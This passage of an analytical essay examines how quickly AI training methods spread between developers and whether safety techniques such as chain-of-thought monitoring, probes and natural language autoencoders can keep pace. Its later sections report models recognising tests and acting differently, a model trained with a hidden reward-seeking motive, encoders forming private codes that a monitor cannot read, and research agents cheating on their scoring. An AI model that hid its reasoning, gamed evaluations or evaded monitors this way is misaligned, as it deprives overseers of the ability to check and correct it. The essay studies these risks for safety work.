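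DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build large language models. Cottier thinks they lacked the insight that these models were so useful and improved so predictably with size. For most other organisations, the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by finding people who had trained models that large. Good data and algorithms were not much of a barrier, since data was cheap by comparison and researchers had published most of the ideas.

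Following was much cheaper than leading, as Cottier's estimates show:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

GPT-3's total cost could have been anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Reproducing it later cost less, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient and partly because others had published software and advice in the meantime. Money could also make up for some lack of skill. Cottier thought that only the best three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3 on a computing budget of $2 million, while a team with $10 million could make more mistakes and would need only about four people with a combined two years of relevant experience.

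Publicity about GPT-3's capabilities sped up imitators the most, followed by sponsors who gave them computing power and by free software for training large models. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, smaller models, tools and descriptions of methods each make the next step easier, even if the original model stays private. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, but others still built similar models.

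Cottier estimates that both companies also delayed publication, OpenAI by four months for GPT-3 and DeepMind by nine months for Gopher. DeepMind's lag was closer to eleven months than seven when measured from the date OpenAI could have published. Anyone relying on published papers would have thought it was well over a year.

Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its work on GPT-3 and on how models improve with size, another developer would have made an equivalent discovery in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months. This is one researcher's estimate from one family of models, and the industry now has far more money and many more experienced people. It is still the best evidence of how long a developer can delay others by not publishing.

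### How far behind the followers are now

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download.

Epoch combines many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and it counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. That threshold is generous, and when Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months.

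Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above the 150.0 GPT-5 scored in August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November. By the stricter test, Kimi had therefore caught up with the frontier of five months earlier, just before Gemini 3 Pro came out. An older Epoch estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 put the average lag at three months by the looser test, so the gap has not closed and may have widened a little.

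Other measurements mostly suggest that the gap between open-weight and closed models is longer than four months. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. However, some private testers use outside companies to run the open models, which may make those models look worse than they are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test that asks about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Closed developers may also hold back their best systems, which would leave those systems out of the comparison.

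*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index from Epoch's and got a similar result. It found in June that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index, against 51 for GLM-5.2. A short lag can therefore mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast.

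The frontier developers are much closer to one another. In Epoch's data, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February 2026, scoring 155.3 and 155.9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. The margins of error are several points wide, so the models were practically level. Meta reached 155.1 in April. These gaps are too short for a company to have copied a method after a rival's release and trained a new model with it. The companies were more likely already working on similar things.

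Models with equal test scores are not always equally useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the excitement over its results in January 2025. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which came out in mid-2026, can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its money. The claim about R1 is too sweeping to be literally true, but it suggests that open models once lagged for much longer in practical usefulness than in test scores.

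### How fast it gets cheaper to catch up

Followers can keep up partly because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. The standard estimate is that the computing needed to get the same result from pre-training fell by about two-thirds each year from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) argues that followers have recently cut their computing needs much faster than that.

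The calculation covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For a given level of ability on an index of ten tests, it lists the models that reached that level with less computing than any earlier one, then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the computing needed falls each year. At one level, six such models from January to September 2025 give a 16.5-fold fall per year. The rates at other levels range from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold per year. The median is 16-fold, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold. The overall guess for the next year is a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

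One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took the wide spread of results as a sign that the method was unreliable. They first blamed two models that had used an unusual amount of computing for their ability, but withdrew that objection when a rerun without them left the median at 16× per year and lowered the average only to 44×. They still thought the figures were too high, because newer models may be better tuned to the tests, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models shift some of the computing from training to use. But they agreed that a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given ability was too low an estimate, and predicted a fall of about thirteenfold for one particular level of ability.

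These rates give a rough idea of how long a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would have to wait before it could afford the same ability:

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Wait to make up a tenfold disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 20 times | 9 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

In practice, developers have sometimes caught up faster. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about an eleventh of the computing. Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computing speculative, so this comparison is only a rough indication.

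It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from new algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could alter some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Epoch suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data instead. If so, developers who are behind can often catch up without learning any new method, and the speed at which they do so is weak evidence of how fast a new architecture would spread.

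### How much of the progress is secret

Companies could keep a lead if they had techniques that others could not copy. To find out how much such techniques matter, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their statistical model splits each model's MMLU-Pro score into the effects of training compute, release date (representing progress that everyone shares), company (representing its own techniques), and whatever is peculiar to the individual model.

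The statistical model is based on the odds of a right answer, corrected for guessing. Ten times as much computing adds 0.79 to the logarithm of these odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in computing as a power of ten. Releasing an AI model in the last third of the period instead of the first added 0.69, so shared progress over less than two years had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much computing (10^(0.69/0.79)).

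Some companies gained more from their own techniques. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of the same computing as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Most of Microsoft's models were small, and such advantages seem to be largest in small models. Even within one company, models near the top of the range used their computing 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom, after allowing for release date.

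Across all 809 models, computing power explains 32% of the differences in scores, and differences in technique between companies explain 14 to 18%. Shared progress explains only 3 to 10%, depending on the models included, and nearly half is specific to individual models. Computing power matters far more at the frontier. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best models at the beginning and end of the period. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to computing power.

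In the invented case, the riskier method B costs a third as much as method A. That advantage is smaller than 7.5 times, so a rival without B might make up for it with ordinary improvements or a bigger budget. But the leader can use the same improvements and would still benefit from B. Mertens and colleagues also conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, because part of each company's efficiency is specific to that company.

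The analysis excludes reasoning models because its data do not include the computing those models use while answering. It therefore omits outcome-based training, the clearest recent case of a new method changing what models can do. It also relies on outside estimates of the computing behind several closed models, although the pattern held without those models.

### How much computing it takes to find a method

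If discovering a method takes a huge data centre, only a few companies can do it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

Many of the 36 innovations took little computing to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, some 500,000 times fewer than the training of GPT-4. Nine of the innovations took almost no computing in total because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing some of them required many chips at once. Barnett estimated that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more computing than went into GPT-2. The result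 is the same for a limit of eight H100s, a standard Nvidia chip for AI.

However, among innovations that took significant computing, the amount developers used grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that continues until 2028, a typical innovation will need around a thousand H100s. Barnett's totals also cover only published experiments. They leave out closed models, post-training, failed attempts, and later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large models.

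In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, another review of the record, a University of Chicago team reports that researchers needed large amounts of computing both to develop the biggest past advances and to show that they worked. They could not find these advances in small models and then scale them up. This is compatible with Barnett's count if coming up with an idea takes little computing but proving it takes a lot. DeepSeek's early attempts at outcome-based training fit that pattern, since they failed on small models and succeeded on a large one. Byrnes's scenario, in which tens of thousands of groups could build a dangerous system on modest hardware, works only if little computing is enough at every stage, from the idea to the working system.

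### How ideas and abilities travel

Published papers are the most obvious way for new methods to spread between developers. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett identified in DeepSeek-V3, only five came from DeepSeek, and the rest came from other people's published work. In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the leading companies would publish less, and OpenAI's silence about Astra's loops fits that forecast.

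Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which asks how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might compete, points out that researchers move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French company, but the richest companies also poach. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Staff moves therefore spread methods through the industry without clearly favouring developers who are behind.

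Just knowing that a method works can sometimes help other developers catch up. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first had done it. Once one company has proved that a method works, others can put effort into it without wondering whether to try. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Several companies had reasoning models within about six months of o1-preview. Companies can't easily prevent this kind of spread, because selling a better product reveals that one is possible.

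Training on a rival's outputs, often called distillation, copies the ability without needing the method. It takes surprisingly little data. Researchers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch mentions an estimate that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Much smaller copies are weaker. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch thinks distillation can cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold, which makes it the most useful of the routes.

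In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies claim that distillation lets these companies develop models much faster and more cheaply, but the summary gives no figures for the speed or the cost.

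The claims about Astra are harder to confirm. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that they rest largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has published logs or training data to support them. Moonshot has previously denied building its models this way. Attempts to copy models are better documented in general. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts since July to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

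A company can train on Astra's answers without learning how to build a looped network. Distillation could therefore let rivals keep up without adopting a method that is harder to align. But it could stop working when the stronger model uses such a method. If a model did more of its thinking without writing it down, its text would contain less of what made it good, and a rival that wanted the ability might have to copy the design too. This is still a guess, but OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment that tested something close to it. It trained one copy of a model on a stronger model's exact reasoning, and another copy on what a customer sees, including a summary of the reasoning.

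According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a copy that saw the original model's exact reasoning usually did better at first than one that did not. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the most computing OpenAI tested. With less computing, the other copy did better. Seeing the reasoning helps, but a determined developer can copy a model without seeing much of its reasoning.

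Distillation can also copy a model's abilities without the safeguards that limit how people use it, as OpenAI points out. Even if the leading developer has solved the safety problems of its own method, its followers' models may not benefit.

Methods can also spread through theft. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses the early atomic bomb as a guide. Two spies independently gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviets copied it for their first test. Altogether, the Soviets received about 10,000 pages of technical material. The spying saved them time, but they could have built a bomb within a few years without it. The essay concludes that spies transfer simple, abstract ideas most easily, so they matter more to AI if progress depends on new ideas than if it depends on scale. A method with a simple core, like looping or rewarding correct answers, is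 easy to steal. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but does not learn from it how to build the next one.

### What holds them up

Secrecy slows the spread of new methods most when outsiders don't know there is anything to look for. Cottier believes that delays in publishing GPT-3 and Gopher probably slowed others significantly, though he did not estimate by how much. Secrecy is harder to maintain once a model is on sale, but companies are getting better at it. OpenAI says that attacks meant to recover Astra's earlier reasoning worked 54% of the time against its original protections and 0.2% of the time against those of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's defences reportedly cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%, and sources told The Information that this was why the Chinese companies turned to OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK.

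Secrecy keeps a dangerous method away from rivals, but also from outside researchers who might work out how to make it safe.

Computing power is a more lasting barrier. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Even if a company learned exactly how a rival's model worked on the day of its release, Epoch AI estimates that it would need about three months to train its own, while the rival kept improving. In practice it would take longer, because written instructions leave out much of what makes a method work. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy other developers' methods.

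Epoch concludes that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. It expects the gap between Chinese and American companies to stay about the same or grow over the next two or three years, because of export controls and American spending on data centres. Leaders may also pull ahead by using their best models to speed up their own research. Barnett thinks export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new algorithms, since China already has enough chips for that research. Both can be right, because a rival might know about a new method at once and still lack the chips to use it widely.

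Tacit skill is knowledge that people have but find hard to write down, such as when to stop a training run that is going wrong. Huginn's developers, for instance, needed three attempts to train the model. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, as the clearest example. Spies can't steal it, and students learn it slowly from a good supervisor. Tacit skill spreads best when people change jobs. Since the handful of frontier developers already have plenty of skilled people, the need for tacit skill protects them from newcomers much more than from one another.

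The barriers therefore do the least to slow copying by the companies where a harder-to-align method would do the most damage, because those companies already have the chips, staff and customers.

### If only the leader waits

Suppose a leading developer discovers method B and finds that nobody can check the models built with it. It decides not to use B until safety researchers have suitable techniques, which takes 18 months instead of the 12 assumed earlier. Its rivals don't wait, and they have models built with B in use after four months.

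The 18-month figure is invented, and the four-month figure is borrowed from Epoch's measure of how far open-weight models trail in capability, because nobody has measured how long frontier developers take to adopt each other's methods. The real delay could be shorter than four months if rivals are already working on B when the leader finds it, or longer if they have to learn the method and then train a new model.

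| Months since the discovery | Leader | Rivals | Techniques for checking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | waits | have not caught up | missing |
| 4 to 18 | waits | use B unchecked | missing |
| From 18 | can use B safely | can use B safely | ready |

The leader's restraint protects people for the first four months. For the next 14 months, other developers are using unchecked systems, and the leader is competing against them with a more expensive method.

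A leader that keeps B secret may gain more time, since rivals would have to find it themselves instead of copying it. If that took them six months, as Cottier estimated for GPT-3, the unprotected period would be 12 months instead of 14. Across his range of one to 18 months, the unprotected period would be between 17 months and zero.

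## Whether safety methods can catch up with a new method

How long people use a new method unchecked depends on how fast rivals adopt it and how fast safety researchers learn to check it. In the example of the waiting leader, the researchers needed 18 months. The actual time would depend on how much of their earlier work still applied. Some usually would, because different safety techniques rely on different properties of a system, and a new method may change only a few of them.

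### What each kind of technique relies on

Training a model on human preferences or a written set of principles requires a system that learns from feedback or text and a judge who can tell good behaviour from bad. It doesn't require a particular architecture. OpenAI used preference training on GPT-3, and DeepSeek could still use it on R1, which had learned to reason in a different way. But a technique that can still be used may achieve less. In Anthropic's cheating experiment, safety training improved the model's behaviour in conversations but not when it worked as an agent.

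Reading a model's chain of thought works as a safety method only if the model has to write out its reasoning and uses words in their usual sense. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) offers evidence that language models met the first condition in April 2026, since they struggled to carry out complex plans without writing anything down. It calls this limit "a crucial safety margin" for monitoring. Greater serial depth narrows the margin, and Astra's lead in arithmetic done without writing out steps may be an early sign of this.

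Reading a model's internal states requires access to its internal numbers and some way to interpret them. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small program that learns from labelled examples to detect one property, such as whether the model is handling a harmful request. Each probe is fitted to one model, so when the architecture changes, researchers can keep the procedure but have to train new probes.

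Testing behaviour requires only that someone can run the system and judge what it does, so it can be used with almost any new method. But the results go out of date if the system keeps learning after release, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Hidden reasoning therefore weakens chain-of-thought monitoring more than it weakens other safety methods. How much it reduces safety overall depends largely on whether tools for reading a model's internal states can replace that monitoring.

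### Turning internal numbers into words

Researchers can train probes on a model's latent reasoning or try to translate it into text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared these tools with reading ordinary written reasoning on mathematics and question-answering tasks. It found latent reasoning "not necessarily less monitorable", depending on the task and the monitor. For looped models, a September 2026 post cited in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in the setting it tested.

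Anthropic published a more general translation tool in May 2026, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the model they want to study. It works like this:

1. The researchers record the model's internal state at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up the network.
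2. One copy, the *verbalizer*, receives these numbers in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description in English.
3. The other copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reproduced numbers are close to the original ones, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer.

Nobody knows what the numbers mean, but the verbalizer can be trained without that knowledge. Both copies, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, first need to learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text the model had been reading. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode.

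An NLA's score is 1 minus the ratio of its error to the error from always guessing the average state. If those errors are 3 and 10, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation in the internal states was lost in converting them to English and back.

What survived was often useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched, and before the prompt gave any plausible reason to. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions also contained signs in more than 5% of transcripts that the model had recognised a test. On seven of those ten, the model's written reasoning never mentioned a test.

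Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. The model did whatever it expected a reward model to score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with NLAs found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3%. This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in more than five out of six attempts.

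### What the translations miss

NLA descriptions are unreliable in their details. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that they are about 64% accurate on general topics and 24% accurate on specific quotes or numbers. Researchers can check claims about the text a model has read, but they have no ground truth for claims about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and confirm important findings by other means.

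Each NLA also reads only one layer. In the audit, the hidden motive appeared in the output of NLAs trained on layers just below the middle of the network, while the output of those trained on layers two-thirds of the way up included only particular habits that followed from it.

Compute limits how much of a model's work anyone can read this way. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so covering the 8,793 tokens of reasoning that R1 wrote on an average competition problem would take about 4.4 million. When Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness, it instead sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. On one evaluation, this revealed less test awareness than the written reasoning did, because the model had stated its suspicion in a short passage that the sample mostly missed. Reading the chain of thought, where there is one, still takes much less compute.

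Šekrst and Geld (2026) question whether a good score shows that a description is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, they point out that the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify a state, which a sentence can supply while misdescribing what the state does. They apply this to the signs of test awareness, which became rarer when Anthropic's researchers made the prompts more realistic. An internal state that merely registered an artificial-looking prompt would have changed in the same way.

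At worst, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can use. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial test where the right answers were known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so Anthropic's NLAs probably weren't relying on a code. The researchers still think enough training pressure would eventually produce one.

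Researchers also disagree about how much NLAs add to the text that the model has read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that publicly released NLAs mostly summarise that text and rely heavily on invented quotations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that they can do more. In one of its tasks, Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. For almost every phrasing of the questions, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few of its own internal states than from the essays themselves. The descriptions brought out knowledge that the model did not state when asked directly.

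More training may not solve the problem of invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) finds that the standard training procedure makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported claims. It proposes a different training signal that keeps the gain in usefulness and slows the growth in false details.

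How quickly safety methods can catch up with a new method depends partly on how much of this work researchers would have to repeat. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) still works on lightly retrained versions of the model it was built for, and works noticeably worse only for the largest model tested. A new architecture needs a new NLA, but training one can be quick. The main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 chips for Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters.

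Inventing the technique took far longer. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, about three years before Anthropic published a version that worked on its leading models. How long safety work takes to catch up therefore depends mainly on whether a new method requires retraining old tools or inventing new ones.

Long latent reasoning might need new safety methods. These NLA studies used models that reason in text, whose internal states mostly concern the words they are reading and writing. A model that thought for thousands of steps without words might use concepts that English expresses badly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility of "unverbalizable" information, such as a hidden trigger that a model responds to but cannot describe.

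### Automating the repair work

If a new method mostly requires repeating known safety work, AI systems might do much of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tested this on ten faults that already had public tests. These included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed ways to train the fault out of a small open-weight model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw one another's scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

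The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed. For example, a method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test where 1 is perfect closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests. The geometric mean penalises uneven gains, so closing half the gap on each of two tests scores 50%, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other scores 30%. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

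For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied their chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, taking up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not see a result and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

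The difference in cost is easier to trust. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours, though neither figure includes the cost of the chips. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Transfer to larger models is only a modest test of whether a fix would survive a change of method, because a larger language model still uses the same method. The procedure for finding fixes is more likely to carry over than any particular fix. If a new architecture produced a model with the same ten faults, a developer could run the agents on it and probably have candidate fixes within days.

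Catching up depends on having a test for each fault. If a new method produced an unfamiliar fault, someone would first have to notice it and work out how to measure it, which is why Chen and colleagues limit their claim to "well-characterized" failures. They also cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated research can be dangerous where there is no reliable test, because flawed human judgement lets its errors pass. The agents needed monitoring even where tests did exist. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, though in none of the methods reported as results.

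### Whether a fix survives later training

Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That matters because the methods developers are adopting fastest are new ways to train a model after pre-training.

*Alignment midtraining* is meant to make good behaviour last through later training. Before training a model as an assistant, developers continue its pre-training on documents that describe how a well-behaved AI acts and why. If this worked reliably, a developer could instil the right motives early and then use whatever later training was most efficient.

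*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the best case for starting early. The researchers pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, and for one of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs behaving well in difficult situations. When choosing between a good and a harmful action, the model trained without these documents chose the harmful one 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. After both models had gone through the same assistant training, and with a prompt encouraging good behaviour, the figures were 34% and 9%. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training achieved most of the benefit. The method lowered scores on tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points.

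Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how well such effects hold up. In their main experiment, a model assigns trading jobs to crews, either by following a set of fair rules called the Charter or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about the Charter, then on 8,192 decisions in which the Charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two later favoured different crews, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time.

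The researchers repeated this after changing 164 of the 8,192 decisions (2%) to favour the lowest price over the Charter. The model then followed the Charter only 13% of the time. Both versions discussed and endorsed the Charter about equally in conversation, so questioning them would not have revealed the difference.

The effect also carried over weakly to rules that the later training never demonstrated. The 110-billion-parameter model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on text about the Charter. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%.

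Changing the method of later training also weakened the effect. In another model, midtraining raised Charter-following by 34% when the later stage taught the model to imitate examples, but by only 8% when that stage used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often considered the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. The same change from imitation to reward turned assistants into reasoning models. A faulty reward function that rewarded cheating on a few tasks could act like the 164 conflicting decisions.

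Baines and colleagues used an invented setting and mostly ran each condition once. They followed publicly known recipes, and frontier developers may have better ones. The other research they cite is mixed. The effects of midtraining survived reinforcement learning in an Anthropic study, but tended to disappear in an OpenAI study when the model learned to reason. The results of Tice and colleagues don't contradict the stress test, because their later training did not deliberately teach the opposite of the documents. Early alignment training can therefore improve a model whose later training is sound, but it offers little protection against a later method that rewards the wrong things.

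### Faster searching on both sides

AI systems that search for safety fixes can also search for cheaper or stronger methods, and the second search is easier to automate because developers can quickly measure ability on thousands of problems with known answers. Chen and colleagues warn that some alignment failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Their five agents could score about 150 methods in 48 hours because each attempt was short. If every attempt had needed a two-day run, and each agent ran one at a time, they would have scored five. Chen and colleagues suggest training forecasters to predict which experiments are worth running, but still think alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

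Suppose a new method appears every 12 months and takes 12 months to check, so one unchecked method is always in use. If AI doubles the speed of both the search for methods and safety research, there is still one unchecked method at a time, but each stays unchecked for only six months. If AI makes the search for methods four times faster and safety research only twice as fast, a new method appears every three months and takes six to check. Two methods are then unchecked at any time, even though safety research has doubled in speed.

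It is uncertain how close AI systems are to doing such research for a developer. Anthropic tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set used only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

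There are several reasons to discount this result. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The audit covered only ten faults, so a similar score does not mean the model was nearly as well aligned overall. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not propose new training methods, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether AI could discover one.

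Much also depends on how much computing power such a discovery takes. If Barnett's low estimates are right, automated researchers could find new methods on modest hardware. If the University of Chicago review is right, chips will limit the search for new methods too, and automation will speed it up less than one would expect from the falling cost of research labour.

### Which methods would make safety work start again

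The evidence supports a rough sorting of new methods by how much existing safety work they would leave usable:

| New method | Training on preferences or principles | Reading the chain of thought | Reading internal states | Testing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model of the same design | Carries over | Mostly carries over | Tools need retraining | Carries over |
| Outcome-based training | Flawed rewards can undo it | Carries over, but may become less readable | Tools need retraining | Carries over |
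| A few loops | Carries over | Weaker | Tools need retraining | Carries over |
| Long latent reasoning | Carries over | Lost | May need new tools | Carries over |
| Learning after release | Later learning can overwrite it | Carries over if memories stay in text | Tools go out of date | Results go out of date |
| Learning without human text | Loses its usual starting point | Probably lost | Needs new tools | Carries over |

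Christiano's 2016 claim that most alignment work would not depend on the exact architecture holds up fairly well for the methods near the top of the table. A developer that adds layers or a few loops still has a model that learned from human writing and can describe its internal states in English. Most of the extra safety work repeats earlier work, takes days or weeks, and can increasingly be done by AI agents.

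Method B from the invented case is an example of long latent reasoning. Its developer could use preference training and behavioural tests from the first day, and could train probes soon afterwards. Most of the 12-month delay would be spent finding a substitute for reading the model's reasoning. NLAs might shorten it, but if they couldn't translate B's hidden steps, researchers would have to invent a new technique and couldn't reliably predict how long that would take.

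A system like the one Silver plans, with no pre-training and no imitation, would take away much more. Preference training and midtraining both strengthen conduct a model has already picked up from human writing, and this system would have picked up none. An NLA is made from copies of the model it reads, and those copies would be of little use if the model had never learned a human language. Researchers could try to train a separate language model as the translator, but they would have no summaries of familiar text to begin its training with.

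## Whether developers will give up a gain to keep a safer method

Researchers can finish checking a new method in time only if developers wait for them. In the race model, a developer waits only if it has a large lead or does not much mind losing. Some people claim that no developer will ever turn down a more efficient method. In 2026, several companies paused, delayed or shelved work for safety reasons, which partly tests that claim.

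### What researchers asked for in 2025

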